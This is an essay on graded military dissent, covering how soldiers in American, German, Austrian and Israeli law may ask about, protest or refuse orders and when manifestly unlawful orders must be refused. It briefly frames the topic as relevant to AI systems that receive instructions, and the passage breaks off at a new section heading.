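# How soldiers may question orders short of refusal, and which of these practices machines could adopt

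## Orders and the reasons for questioning them

Most armed forces give their members some recognised way of questioning an order. A soldier may ask what it means, object to the superior who gave it, carry it out and complain afterwards, or in a few cases refuse. Military lawyers have long looked for rules that prevent soldiers from disputing so many orders that the army cannot fight, but also from carrying out every crime or blunder their commanders order. Graded dissent is a name for the recognised ways of questioning an order short of refusing it, arranged from mild to strong. Armed forces now also give tasks to AI systems that choose some of their own methods, and the designers of such a system have to decide when it should query an instruction rather than simply carry it out.

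### What an order is and who may give one

The German Military Penal Code, as reproduced in Omnilex's *Wehrstrafgesetz (WStG)*, defines an order as an instruction to behave in a particular way that a military superior gives a subordinate, in writing, orally or otherwise, for one case or generally, and with a claim to obedience. In the Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam*, instructors at a German air force school for non-commissioned officers (the sergeants who lead small groups of soldiers) reduce this to soldier A telling soldier B what to do. It takes little for an instruction to qualify, and in a case from Gesetze Bayern (2021), Bavaria's online collection of laws and judgments, the judges held that telling a scientific officer to accept a document was an order.

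American courts decide whether something is an order more by its content than its form. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook by American military lawyers, reprints the relevant parts of the Manual for Courts-Martial, the US rulebook for military trials, with summaries of the cases. A navy court held in 1982 that the word "please" does not turn an order into a request. Another court could not tell whether "settle down and be quiet" was an order or advice, and an order to a recruit "to train" did not count because it had no content. Telling soldiers to obey the law or do their duty does not count as an order either.

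Whoever gives the order also needs authority to give it, from law, regulation or the custom of the service. Rank usually supplies that authority, but a lower-ranking soldier can sometimes have it over a higher-ranking one. The law professor Dan Maurer (2024), in *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency*, describes a military police sergeant who stops a speeding colonel and orders him to show his licence; the colonel must comply. Conversely, James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest US military court, observes in Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* (2020) that "guidance" from the White House's National Security Council staff is only a suggestion unless it actually comes from the president. The order's purpose matters too. The draft of the German Soldiers Act in the records of the Bundestag, the German parliament, allows superiors to give orders only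 for service purposes and within the law, and makes them responsible for the orders they give. A lawful order, then, is one given by someone entitled to give it, for a service purpose, that does not require breaking the law.

Armies want such orders carried out at once. Winthrop, the classic American writer on military law whom Baker quotes, called obedience "the vital principle of military life". Soldiers stake their lives on what other soldiers are about to do. A platoon crosses an open field, for example, because it expects the mortars to open fire at the agreed minute. Baker adds a constitutional reason, which is that elected civilians control the armed forces through obedience. German soldiers must therefore carry out orders fully, conscientiously and without delay, and the American manual requires immediate compliance unless the order expressly or implicitly allows for delay. Courts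 have tolerated some delay, which leaves soldiers room to ask a question but not to discuss an order at length. In 1954 an air force board acquitted a man of disobedience because his delay in obeying an order to go up to the barracks and go to bed came from a sincere and reasonable choice of how to comply.

### The presumption of lawfulness and the price of disobedience

Soldiers do not have to establish that an order is lawful before they obey it. Under the presumption of lawfulness in the American manual, a military judge may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it does so "at the subordinate's peril". The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. The rule is still in use, as the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals' *United States v. Hayes* (2025) shows. Under the US Defense Department's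 Law of War Manual, subordinates therefore need not screen their superiors' orders for doubtful points of law.

Soldiers who refuse an order take a legal risk. *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025), by the Military Law Task Force, an American campaign group, points out that a judge can normally settle whether an order was lawful only after the soldier has refused or obeyed it. Michael New refused to wear a United Nations beret and insignia on a mission in Macedonia. The appeals court held in 2001 that the order was lawful and that New's own reading of the law was no defence. It also approved the trial judge's decision not to examine whether the president could constitutionally send the troops there, so a soldier may have a legal argument that no court will consider. German law is somewhat more lenient, in that a soldier who disobeys because he wrongly believes that the act would be a crime is not punished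 if he is not to blame for the mistake.

An order is presumed lawful only if it has a valid military purpose and is clear, specific and narrowly drawn. American judges upheld an order that barred a man with newly diagnosed narcolepsy from driving his own car, and rejected one that required a soldier to report on private finances unrelated to the service. The German air force school's slides list unlawful orders separately from orders that a soldier need not follow. An order that breaches a service regulation is only on the first list, so it can be unlawful and still binding.

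An American soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior commissioned officer can face the death penalty in time of war and five years' confinement at other times. Defying a sergeant carries up to one year, and ignoring most other orders up to six months. Commanders rarely go that far over small things. Baker's example is a haircut, which a senior sergeant can deal with or, failing that, a commander can punish without trial. German superiors escalate in a similar way, from instruction to disciplinary fines to the criminal courts. Another Bundeswehr deck, *Befehl und Gehorsam*, quotes the penal provisions, under which a soldier commits the offence of refusal, with up to three years in prison, by rebelling against the order in word or deed or by persisting after the superior has repeated it. Similarly, *§ 12 MilStG Ungehorsam*, on the Austrian legal database JUSLINE, sets a penalty of up to two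 years for a soldier who persists despite a warning. A soldier in either country who objects once, civilly, and complies when the order is repeated has not committed this offence, though he may face a different charge if the hesitation itself does serious harm.

Soldiers who obey orders also run a legal risk. In an American court, acting under orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known it. The protection was once narrower. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the US Supreme Court held a naval captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship on the president's orders, because Congress had implicitly forbidden such seizures.

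### From a question to a refusal

Short of refusal, the mildest thing a subordinate who doubts an order can do is ask what it means or what it is for. A stronger response is to obey under protest, which means telling the superior that he thinks the order is wrong, having the objection noted if he can, and then carrying the order out. German soldiers call an objection made directly to the superior who gave the order a *Gegenvorstellung*. German and Austrian officials have a duty of remonstration, which requires them to report doubts about an instruction's legality to their superiors before carrying it out. A soldier can also obey first and complain later. An American court has listed the channels open to such a soldier: a formal complaint against the commander, the Inspector General of the Defense Department, or a direct approach to a member of Congress. Some crews use scripted challenges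 and let another member take over from someone who ignores them. Under mission command, a superior states the purpose and leaves the method open, so the subordinate may depart from the letter of an instruction to achieve its purpose.

Much dissent is less formal, with the subordinate steering the superior towards a better order. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear arsenal, said that if the president ordered an illegal strike, Hyten would say so, the president would ask what would be legal, and the staff would draw up options. The Orders Project suggests that a lower-level leader who receives an order to shoot protesters in the legs could tell his own soldiers to "demonstrate firmness within the limits of the law". This is clever but a little dangerous, because the superior may believe that the soldiers are carrying out the original order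 when they are carrying out a different one.

Courts show little sympathy for soldiers who go beyond the accepted ways of questioning orders. Captain Lawrence Rockwood disagreed when his superiors put security ahead of an immediate inspection of the National Penitentiary in Haiti. He complained to an Inspector General and then went to inspect the prison himself. The appeals court affirmed his conviction in 1999.

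Each of these practices becomes easier to compare with the others once one has answered five questions about it.

1. What triggers it? It may be an unclear instruction, a suspected crime, a danger that the superior has overlooked or a grievance.
2. Whom does the subordinate tell? The superior who gave the order can correct it fastest; a higher commander, a lawyer or a parliament is more independent and slower.
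3. Does the order wait? An objection has suspensive effect if it puts the order on hold until someone decides. Most do not.
4. Who is responsible afterwards? An objection may shift the blame to the superior who insisted, or it may leave the subordinate exactly where he was, only now with proof that he knew.
5. What record and protection does the dissenter have? American soldiers who write to Congress have statutory protection against reprisals. A sergeant who voices a doubt over the radio may have neither record nor protection.

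A practice can give a soldier good protection and still be too slow to stop an order. A letter to Congress, for example, does nothing to stop an order that the soldier has to carry out in the next minute.

### Unlawful, unwise, immoral

People object to orders for different reasons, and the reason affects whose judgement ought to prevail. For example, the captain of an infantry company might order the sergeant in charge of his mortars to fire on a farmhouse. Mortars throw bombs in a high arc, so their crews often cannot see the target.

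In one version only civilians are in the house, and the sergeant knows it. The order is plainly unlawful, and she can judge that as well as the captain can. Nothing he knows about the wider battle could make it legal to kill a family that is no part of the fighting. But he might know something about the house that she doesn't, such as that a drone has just filmed a machine-gun crew in the barn. A quick exchange of facts would settle most disagreements in this version, and if it confirms that only civilians are inside, the order is so obviously illegal that she has to refuse. The superior is better placed to judge harder legal questions, because he can reach a lawyer. Baker counts about 4,600 uniformed lawyers in the US forces, with posts down to the battalion in the Marine Corps, and argues that an army cannot function if every private has to work out the legality of a weapon or an attack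 for himself.

In another version, enemy troops occupy the farmhouse and the target is lawful, but firing will show the enemy where the mortars are. The sergeant thinks the order unwise. Here the captain is usually better placed to judge, since he may be willing to lose the position to get another platoon across the river, and she may not know that the platoon exists. But she knows more about what is happening around her. If an enemy observer has appeared on the ridge above her, she is probably the first to see it, and the captain needs to hear about it before he decides. That gives her a reason to speak, but the decision remains his because it trades one unit's risk against another's and he is responsible for all of them.

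Suppose, finally, that enemy troops occupy the house and a family is sheltering in the cellar. The law of war permits an attack if the civilian deaths the attacker expects are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. The captain expects the attack to kill three civilians and capture a house that controls the only road, which falls within that limit. The sergeant still thinks the attack is wrong. Rank does not make either of them a better judge of that. The captain knows more about the road's military value, but he knows no more than she does about the worth of the three lives it must be weighed against.

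American law nevertheless supports the captain. Under the manual, conscience, religion and personal philosophy cannot excuse disobedience to a lawful order, and Maurer concludes that illegality is the only legal ground for disobeying, even if refusing on other grounds might show "moral courage". The best justification is that states have agreed on a common limit for civilian harm, and a sergeant who enforces a stricter one replaces a rule that everyone can know in advance with one that only she knows. This reasoning depends little on the captain's wisdom. Whether conscience should count for more when a soldier objects to a whole war is a separate question.

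Soldiers seem to distinguish between legal and moral grounds for questioning an order. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, cites a survey of more than 700 paratroopers from the late 1970s. Those most committed to the military, especially in the higher ranks, were the most likely to endorse obeying legal orders even if they were immoral, but did not endorse obeying clearly illegal orders, such as taking part in war crimes. The survey measured attitudes roughly ten years after the My Lai massacre of 1968, and these attitudes may not predict what people do under fire.

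### Cases on the border

A foolish order can become a negligent one. Suppose the captain has already lost one mortar on that spot, the sergeant has told him so, and he repeats the order without being able to say what it is for. The American manual defines negligence as a lack of the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken, and an officer whose neglect of duty leads to a death can go to prison for eighteen months. The captain may well face that charge. That alone does not entitle the sergeant to refuse, because the order still comes from the right person and concerns a military task. She has two arguments left. The handbook for American military judges, which Maurer quotes, counts a command as illegal if it is "arbitrary and unreasonable", and this one may qualify. Austrian law has a more specific exception, in JUSLINE's *§ 17 MilStG Straflosigkeit der Nichtbefolgung von Befehlen*: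 a soldier goes unpunished for not carrying out an order if changed circumstances have overtaken it and carrying it out would therefore risk serious harm. This would protect a sergeant whose orders date from dawn, before the enemy reached the ridge, but not one whose captain knows about the ridge and wants her to fire anyway. Even then, once she has warned him, he cannot claim afterwards that he was unaware of the danger.

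An order given partly from a corrupt motive can still be valid. Suppose that enemy troops do hold the farmhouse, but the captain also wants it flattened because the owner once cheated him. Under the American manual, a soldier who disobeys an order whose *sole* object is a private end commits no offence under the article on superior officers. German instructors teach the same point with the example of a boss who orders a soldier to clean his private car. But in a 1955 case about enlisted men working in an officers' mess, the court accepted that an order may serve individuals as long as it also benefits the command. The captain's order is therefore valid despite his grudge. This seems right, because the grudge doesn't make the enemy in the house any less dangerous, and because a subordinate who can see the target can seldom tell what the captain's motives are. She can still ask what the fire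 is meant to achieve, which obliges him to name a service purpose or show that he has none.

Most mortar crews face a different problem. They receive a map reference, and whether the order is lawful depends on who is at that spot, which they cannot see. Maurer describes the same problem in the American strikes of 2025 on boats allegedly carrying drugs. The drone operator gets the order through the proper chain of command, it concerns a military mission, and it infringes none of his own rights, but a lay soldier cannot be sure whether it exceeds the president's powers or breaks the statutes on murder. The Law of War Manual limits the duty to refuse where the subordinate is not competent to judge whether the rule has been broken. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar line in a 2009 judgment reported in the criminal-law journal HRR Strafrecht. Under that judgment, a subordinate normally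 has no duty to investigate the facts and must obey promptly, but may still have to raise an objection (*Gegenvorstellung*).

Responsibility in such cases passes to whoever holds the facts, which is fair only if someone up the chain has examined them. Baker calls the arrangement a compact, in which soldiers obey and the command ensures that orders get a proper legal review. Maurer reports that the US defence secretary dismissed the senior lawyers of the army and the air force in February 2025, calling them potential "roadblocks", and that the boat strikes went ahead over the objections of senior military counsel. A drone operator who relies on the presumption of lawfulness depends on those reviews but cannot tell whether anyone heeded them.

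### Deferring on wisdom but not on legality

There is a good case for giving the superior the last word on whether an order is wise but not on whether it is lawful. Whether a plan is sensible depends on information and trade-offs that the superior mostly has and the subordinate mostly lacks. But the superior's authority comes from the law, so he cannot use it to change the law; as Baker puts it, a commander chooses among lawful options and does not get to decide what the law is. Liability is another reason for the distinction. The captain answers for a bad plan, but the sergeant is personally liable for a crime she knew to be one, and it would be odd to make her defer on a question for which a court may convict her. Unwise and unlawful orders also harm different people. Soldiers accept, by serving, that they may suffer from their commander's mistakes, but the family in the farmhouse has accepted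 no such risk.

The objection is that nobody on a battlefield can sort the grounds so neatly. Legal standards already contain judgements of wisdom and of morals. Whether the three deaths in the cellar are excessive depends on what the attack will gain, so if the sergeant is right that the house no longer commands any ground, the unwise order has become unlawful even though the number of deaths is the same. Under US Army doctrine, soldiers must disobey "an unlawful or immoral order", which contradicts the manual under which a court would try them. For both kinds of order, the first step the doctrine prescribes is to find out what the superior intended, by asking him if necessary. Maurer notes that American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order. His proposed definition would include any order that is not clear, specific and narrowly drawn to achieve something "reasonably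 necessary" to the mission, and many orders that are merely foolish might fail that test. From his experience of taking orders and later advising on them, he also suspects that soldiers seldom question legality when the superior is senior, the task routine and the trust high. No one has surveyed this, but if he is right, most subordinates never consider which ground applies.

Much of this is true, but it weakens the distinction less than it seems to. The sergeant can ask whether the captain knows about the family in the cellar without first deciding whether she thinks the attack is criminal, pointless or cruel. The question is the same in each case, and his answer may settle all three worries. She needs the distinction only if he hears her out and repeats the order. She then has to decide whether to fire, and under current law only the first reason, that the attack is criminal, would excuse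 her for not doing so.

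## When refusal becomes a duty: manifestly unlawful orders

Once the mortar sergeant's captain knows that only civilians are in the farmhouse and repeats the order to fire, asking again would gain nothing, and obeying under protest would still kill the family. Such an order is manifestly unlawful, or "patently illegal" in American texts, meaning that a person of ordinary sense would recognize it as illegal. Most rulings on how obvious the illegality must be come from trials that followed massacres, where the men who did the shooting argued that they had been ordered to do it.

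### The tests

When the Allies tried the Nazi leadership at Nuremberg, Article 8 of the tribunal's charter allowed superior orders to reduce a defendant's sentence but not to serve as a defence. *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders* (Colangelo, 2018) traces the modern duty to disobey to this rule. The rule is reasonable for ministers and generals who helped make the policy, but harsh on a nineteen-year-old private. Many national armies excuse a subordinate who neither knew nor should have known that the order was unlawful.

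The American defence of acting under orders, Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, is of this kind. A soldier who knew the order was unlawful loses the defence, even if its unlawfulness was not obvious. The official commentary, which The Orders Project reprints, treats carrying out a lawful order as justified and carrying out an unlawful one in ignorance as only excused. A soldier who kills someone under an order he did not know was unlawful has therefore still done a wrong, but the court does not blame him for it.

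The leading case is Lieutenant William Calley's. In March 1968 American infantry killed between 350 and 500 civilians in the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai, and Calley had many of them herded into a ditch and shot. According to *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?* (Ford, 2017), his defence was that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had told him to kill "every living thing". When Calley radioed that his platoon had rounded up many unarmed people, Medina supposedly answered "waste them". Medina denied giving these orders.

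The trial judge told the military jury that an order to kill unresisting captives would have been illegal, and that such an order would excuse Calley unless he knew it was illegal or a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The jury convicted him of murdering 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the judge should have asked what a person of "the commonest understanding" would have known, a more lenient test. In 1973 the majority ruled that the wording made no difference, because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that he could not kill these people. One judge dissented and would have given the jury the more lenient test.

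The ruling left open how much the ordinary person is supposed to know. The answer seems to depend partly on the soldier's job. After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, some guards pleaded superior orders. The plea failed, even though the commanding general had authorised dogs, sleep deprivation and extreme temperatures. Ford explains that the army expected anyone assigned to detainees to know which techniques its field manual allowed, so a guard could deny knowingly breaking the rules only by admitting that he had neglected to learn them. But in *United States v. Smith* (2010), the appeal of a dog handler, the judges suggested that it may matter whether an order is unlawful because of an administrative defect or because it commands a crime. A soldier can more easily overlook an administrative defect, such as a missing signature, than the cruelty of what he is doing.

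Israeli judges had drawn a similar line a decade before My Lai. On 29 October 1956, the first day of the Suez war, the army brought forward a curfew on Arab villages inside Israel to five in the afternoon, and a battalion commander of the border police told his men to shoot anyone outdoors. Workers from the village of Kafr Qasim came home unaware of the change, and the platoon there killed nearly fifty people, including women and children. Some platoons in neighbouring villages had the same instructions but let people through. A military court convicted eight of the men and held that a soldier must refuse an order when its illegality flies over it like a "black flag". The judges distinguished this from a formal or half-hidden illegality that only a lawyer could find, and wrote that anyone whose eye is not blind and whose heart is not corrupt can see the flag.

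The American test depends on what a person would have understood, whereas the Israeli court also relied on revulsion. The two tests usually give the same result, but some obvious crimes are not revolting. For example, armies teach recruits that moving ammunition in a truck marked with a red cross breaches the law of war, though few people would be revolted by it. The American wording covers such an order better.

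Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains the same idea. A subordinate escapes responsibility only if he had a legal obligation to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful under the article, so in practice the defence is available only to soldiers accused of war crimes. In its 2005 study of the customary law that binds all states, the International Committee of the Red Cross set out the defence and the duty to disobey as separate rules. Rule 155, which is for courts, denies the defence to a subordinate who knew that the act was unlawful or should have known because it was manifestly so. Under Rule 154, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

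### Obey, ask or refuse

Most orders are plainly lawful. In Ford's example, a subordinate is ordered to advance along one route but would prefer another. She may say so, but she must take the route she was given.

A few orders are plainly unlawful, and a soldier must refuse them even if her superior insists. The US Law of War Manual lists as examples firing on the shipwrecked and killing defenceless people who have submitted and are under effective physical control. *Fact Sheet Refusing Unlawful Orders*, from the American watchdog group POGO, adds orders to give no quarter, meaning to leave no survivors. The duty to refuse does not require her to stop other soldiers, as the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did when he landed between American soldiers and villagers at My Lai.

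Doubtful orders fall between these and are still presumed lawful. A soldier who obeys an order that proves unlawful is excused if she did not know it was unlawful, but a soldier who refuses an order that proves lawful has committed an offence. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war illegal. The military judge would not let him argue the point, and the army eventually discharged him under other than honourable conditions. Captain Nathan Michael Smith also doubted the legality of his war, the campaign against the Islamic State, but he deployed to Kuwait in 2016 and sued from there. He lost because the court left the decision to wage war to the political branches, but he had not disobeyed any order.

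The law thus pushes a subordinate with doubts towards obedience, so graded dissent matters most for doubtful orders. Questioning the legality of a plainly lawful order is pointless, and complying with a plainly unlawful one is a crime even if the soldier protests first. For a doubtful order, a question may produce the fact that settles the matter. US Army doctrine, which Maurer quotes, advises soldiers with a complex question to seek legal counsel, and to rely on their own best judgement only if there is no time. The Law of War Manual adds that nobody should read an order as implicitly authorising a violation of the law of war. A soldier told to "clear the village" must therefore take it to mean clearing it lawfully, and has a good reason to ask if the superior might have meant something else.

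A subordinate can lose her defence by asking, however. The American defence fails if the accused *knew* the order was unlawful, so a sergeant who asks what is in the house and learns that it is a family loses a protection she would have kept by not asking. The ordinary-person test removes only part of this incentive not to ask, because it covers what was obvious and not what a question would have revealed. Calley did ask, by his own account, when he reported the unarmed people over the radio, and the answer he claimed to have received could only have made his position worse.

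One operation can produce both doubtful and plainly unlawful orders. In the American strikes on alleged drug boats (Maurer counts at least 35 in 2025), the order to fire the first missile at a boat was doubtful. CNN and the *Washington Post* reported that during the first of these strikes the defence secretary ordered the chain of command to "kill them all", and a second missile killed two survivors. Maurer writes that if the secretary did say this, it was an order to give no quarter, which the admiral in charge should have disobeyed. A drone operator who knew that shipwrecked men were in the water could have recognised such an order as unlawful without any view on presidential powers.

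### How high to set the line

The American law professor Mark Osiel has long criticised the manifest-illegality rule for catching only the crudest crimes. In his account, an order is manifestly illegal if it would be criminal in any tactical circumstances, and this is obvious from its moral gravity, the clarity of the rule it breaks and the irregular way it was given. If a soldier needs situational judgement to see that an order is unlawful, it is not manifestly so. Osiel also observes that courts develop the law very little, since prosecutors tend to bring only "the very easiest cases which involve obvious atrocities". Most unlawful killing in war is less obvious, as when a patrol fires on a car that came too fast towards a checkpoint, or a commander approves a strike for too small a gain. Recognising the wrong in such cases requires knowing the circumstances, so the rule excuses the subordinate.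 Even an order to commit an atrocity may lack the irregularity that Osiel mentions if it is given on the proper form through the proper channels. He would replace the rule with a broader one that excuses only reasonable mistakes about an order's legality, so that soldiers have a motive to think.

The usual reply is that soldiers would then have to judge what they cannot know. Colangelo writes that the entire command structure would "crumble" if subordinates second-guessed orders of marginal or debatable legality. Colangelo gives little support for this, and soldiers in several armies already have some duty to raise doubts without command breaking down. But the narrower point about knowledge is sound. Ford notes that subordinates must carry out a commander's reasonable judgement about civilian casualties even if they would have judged differently, and they rarely have the commander's information.

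Colangelo's own proposal shows how hard it is to keep situational judgement out of the test. He argues that a nuclear strike near civilians would most likely be manifestly illegal if conventional weapons could achieve the same or similar military objectives. To apply this, an officer must know what conventional weapons could have done, which depends on the target, the available aircraft and the enemy's defences. Colangelo answers that only people with enough information to refuse are liable, so an officer's risk depends partly on his place in the chain of command. This seems right, and it changes what "manifest" means, because the same order could be manifestly unlawful to a general at headquarters and merely doubtful to the crew.

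American courts have also applied the rule to orders less serious than atrocities. *United States v. Cherry* concerned two soldiers whose platoon leader had told them to stop if their vehicle developed mechanical trouble. One of them, a junior enlisted man, apparently told the driver to keep going. The judges thought this was patently illegal, if it was an order at all, because no military need justified a man of his rank countermanding the platoon leader. So an order can be plainly unlawful because the wrong person gave it, and recognizing this takes a little knowledge of the situation. Osiel's definition is stricter than the standard some judges apply.

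Another weakness of his proposal is that it would make obedience riskier without making refusal safer. American courts already convict soldiers who mistakenly refuse a doubtful order. If they also convicted soldiers who unreasonably obeyed, the frightened nineteen-year-old under fire would have less room to avoid both offences. A lower threshold is fair only if the law also excuses reasonable refusals. A duty to ask, rather than a duty to refuse, would bring much of the benefit, since a soldier who asks does not have to be right.

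### A duty without a penalty of its own

The American duty to refuse has a weaker basis than soldiers are usually told. Maurer writes in *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security, that the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute that governs American soldiers, does not define unlawful orders or make obeying one an offence in itself. He adds that whether an order was patently illegal affects a verdict only after a soldier has obeyed it, committed a crime and pleaded the order as a defence. Soldiers who obey a manifestly unlawful order are liable for the act itself. For torture, Ford lists charges of dereliction of duty, cruelty and maltreatment, and general misconduct.

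This seldom matters for massacres, because the killing is itself murder. It matters more when the crime lies in using the troops at all. The Posse Comitatus Act provides up to two years in prison for anyone who wilfully uses the army to execute the laws without authority from Congress or the Constitution. That describes the officials who send the soldiers better than a private who checks licences at a roadblock. He may have obeyed an unlawful order, but it is hard to say what offence he committed.

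Maurer wants Congress to close the gap by making it a crime to give an unlawful order knowingly or recklessly, or to pass one down knowingly, and by adding a duty to disobey unlawful orders to the existing offence of dereliction. By contrast, Eugene Fidell, an editor of The Orders Project's handbook, thought in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as it could be, given the unpredictability of operations, and that soldiers with serious doubts should ask a military lawyer unless they had to act at once. Maurer is more convincing on the missing definition than on the new duty. His definition is so broad that a soldier who obeyed a sloppily drafted order about off-duty conduct would technically be derelict, with only the defence of superior orders to protect him. His proposal for doubtful orders is more promising. Leaders who are substantially uncertain whether an order they give or receive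 is lawful would have to take reasonable measures, including consulting a military lawyer where practicable.

### What American troops say they would refuse

All these tests assume that an ordinary soldier can recognise a plainly criminal order. Charli Carpenter, Geraldine Santoso and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops between 13 and 30 June 2025 and published the results in The Conversation as *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). Only 9% said that they would "obey any order", 9% did not know and 2% had no comment. The remaining 80% are the "4 in 5" in the title.

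The researchers also asked the troops to describe an unlawful order in their own words. About a quarter described orders that were "obviously wrong", "obviously criminal" or "obviously unconstitutional", which is close to the legal test, and 8% described immoral orders. Just over 40% gave examples. The most common was harming civilians, which 26% of the whole sample mentioned unprompted. More respondents appealed to international law than to American law.

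The answers about particular acts were less reassuring. Respondents could choose acts so obviously unlawful that they would have to disobey. According to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), a short summary of the lab's report, 45% chose shooting unarmed civilians, the act for which Calley went to prison. For other acts, 43% chose starving a civilian population, 37% torturing prisoners and 35% firebombing a city. Deporting people without due process came lowest, at 27%. Respondents who did not choose an act would not necessarily commit it.

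The wording and order of the questions affected the answers. Of the troops who had not first answered questions about the duty to disobey, 69% said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, compared with 56% of those who had. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. These results suggest that many people recognize such a crime better after a prompt, although the judges in Calley's case assumed that anyone would recognize it unaided. *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* reports a separate experiment on American service members, in which a pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made respondents more willing to disobey unlawful orders, while one from military leaders had no effect. The November 2025 video in which six members of Congress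 reminded troops that they could refuse illegal orders was not bipartisan.

The Conversation article gives no sampling method or margin of error, and what people say in a questionnaire is weak evidence of what they would do. Carpenter herself calls the question of whether troops would really disobey "murkier" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Some respondents said they would confront the superior, and others said they would ask questions, create diversions, go absent without leave or fall "violently ill". The criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases of disobedience, found that open refusal works best and that one refusal makes others easier. But refusal is not always enough. Ford describes a company first sergeant in Iraq who ordered his men to shoot four prisoners beside a canal in revenge for dead comrades. Some refused, and others joined in the killing.

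### Bridges and power plants in Iran

In April 2026 the United States threatened to destroy Iran's bridges and power plants. A soldier cannot obey or refuse a threat, so the question is what an order to carry it out would have had to contain to be manifestly unlawful.

Bridges and power plants can sometimes be lawful targets. Under the usual definition, an attacker may strike an object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A bridge that carries missile launchers to the coast qualifies, and so may a power station that feeds a radar network. The United States reads the definition broadly enough to include some industry that sustains a war. American aircraft attacked the electricity supplies of Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999. On Osiel's definition, an order to destroy one named bridge could hardly ever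 be manifestly unlawful, because one can always imagine circumstances that would make it legal.

The order would become plainly unlawful if it stated an unlawful purpose, such as leaving the population without light and water until its government gave in. Civilian suffering would then be the aim of the attack, and no fact about the grid could make it lawful. An order to hit a bridge while refugees were crossing, so as to kill them, would also be plainly unlawful. An order to destroy every power plant in the country, whatever each one supplied, comes close, because it rules out the target-by-target examination the law requires. A government lawyer might reply that the national grid is a single military target. That argument is weak for a small plant that serves a hospital and a few villages, but it would probably leave someone without legal training unsure whether the order was unlawful.

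It is harder to say whether an order to retaliate is manifestly unlawful. Ford calls reprisals clearly illegal, citing Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, but that article protects civilians in the enemy's hands, such as the inhabitants of an occupied town, more clearly than those in a city under bombardment. Colangelo, writing about nuclear strikes, thinks the doctrine of belligerent reprisal may give a defence to people who carry out an attack that remains illegal. If experienced lawyers disagree about this, a pilot cannot be expected to see that a retaliatory strike is plainly illegal, unless her orders are to kill civilians in revenge.

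Attacking an otherwise lawful target might still kill too many civilians. A blackout can kill people days later, when hospital generators run out of fuel or water pumps stop, and lawyers disagree about how many of these deaths the attacker must count in advance. Ford leaves this kind of judgement to the commander as long as it is reasonable.

The public threat might also matter. The Law of War Manual lets subordinates presume that an order is lawful "absent specific knowledge to the contrary". A president's announcement that he will destroy all the bridges is some evidence of why a particular bridge is on the target list, but it isn't specific knowledge about that bridge, because the staff may have removed the unlawful targets before the order reached the crew. It does give the crew a reason to ask whether a lawyer has reviewed the target and what military use it has. The planning officer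 who compiles the list can see whether anyone has answered those questions for each target. If he is told to include every bridge regardless of the answers, he may have a duty to refuse, while the pilots who receive one target each still have only a reason to ask.

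## Asking for clarification and obeying under protest

Soldiers routinely ask about orders without disagreeing with them. A mortar crew repeats a call for fire back to the observer to avoid shelling the wrong map square. A subordinate with doubts can likewise ask for clarification, because a superior has little reason to object to a request that makes his order more precise. If she still has doubts after his answer, and the order is not so plainly criminal that she must refuse, she can obey under protest.

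### How to ask

The Orders Project's one-page sheet *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* (2025) advises American troops to restate the order or request written clarification, and to make sure they know who the order comes from. Restating takes a few seconds. If a mortar sergeant answers "Six rounds on the farmhouse at the crossroads, now?", a captain who meant the ruined barn behind it can correct her.

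A soldier needs to know who issued an order because the captain who gives it may only be passing it on and may be unable to change it. In a 1953 case in the sourcebook of The Orders Project, prosecutors charged a man with disobeying a captain who had merely transmitted the commanding general's order, and the court held that they had named the wrong officer. In 1961 the same court ruled differently about a major who had passed on a colonel's order, because the major had put his own rank behind it and added a requirement. The source also matters because an order that looks valid may be illegal if it rests on an unlawful command from higher up.

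The sheet leaves out what is probably the most useful step, naming the fact that causes the doubt. "Sir, there are children in the yard" is better than "Sir, I think this is unlawful" because the captain can check a fact with the drone operator in a minute, whereas a legal argument may need a lawyer.

A soldier may ask for an order in writing so that there is evidence it was given. Under the American manual, an order is binding in any form as long as it is understandable, so a soldier cannot refuse to obey until it is written down. In the Abu Ghraib dog handler's appeal, the judges rejected his argument about lawful orders partly because no evidence showed that anyone had given the order he described. A commander in a firefight will not stop to write an order down, but the sergeant can repeat it over the radio where others hear it, or enter it in the log with the time. In an office, a subordinate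 can send her superior her own summary of the order, which he must then correct or let stand.

Questioning an order can also become disobedience. If an order requires immediate compliance, an American soldier commits the offence as soon as he refuses and shows that he means to defy it. If the order needs preparation, he must start preparing at once. In 1984 a court upheld this against a man who refused three times when his lieutenant told him to ride guard on a truck, then walked out of the office. The sergeant should therefore have her crew aim the mortar and ready the bombs while she asks. If the order is for tomorrow, she has more freedom to question it, because even saying that she intends to disobey is not yet disobedience.

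A soldier's tone also matters, because disrespect towards a superior sergeant carries up to six months' confinement. The superior can also end the conversation with another order. In 1992, a navy court held that telling a man to "shut up" just after he had spoken disrespectfully about an officer was a specific command to stop talking.

### Whether the order waits for the answer

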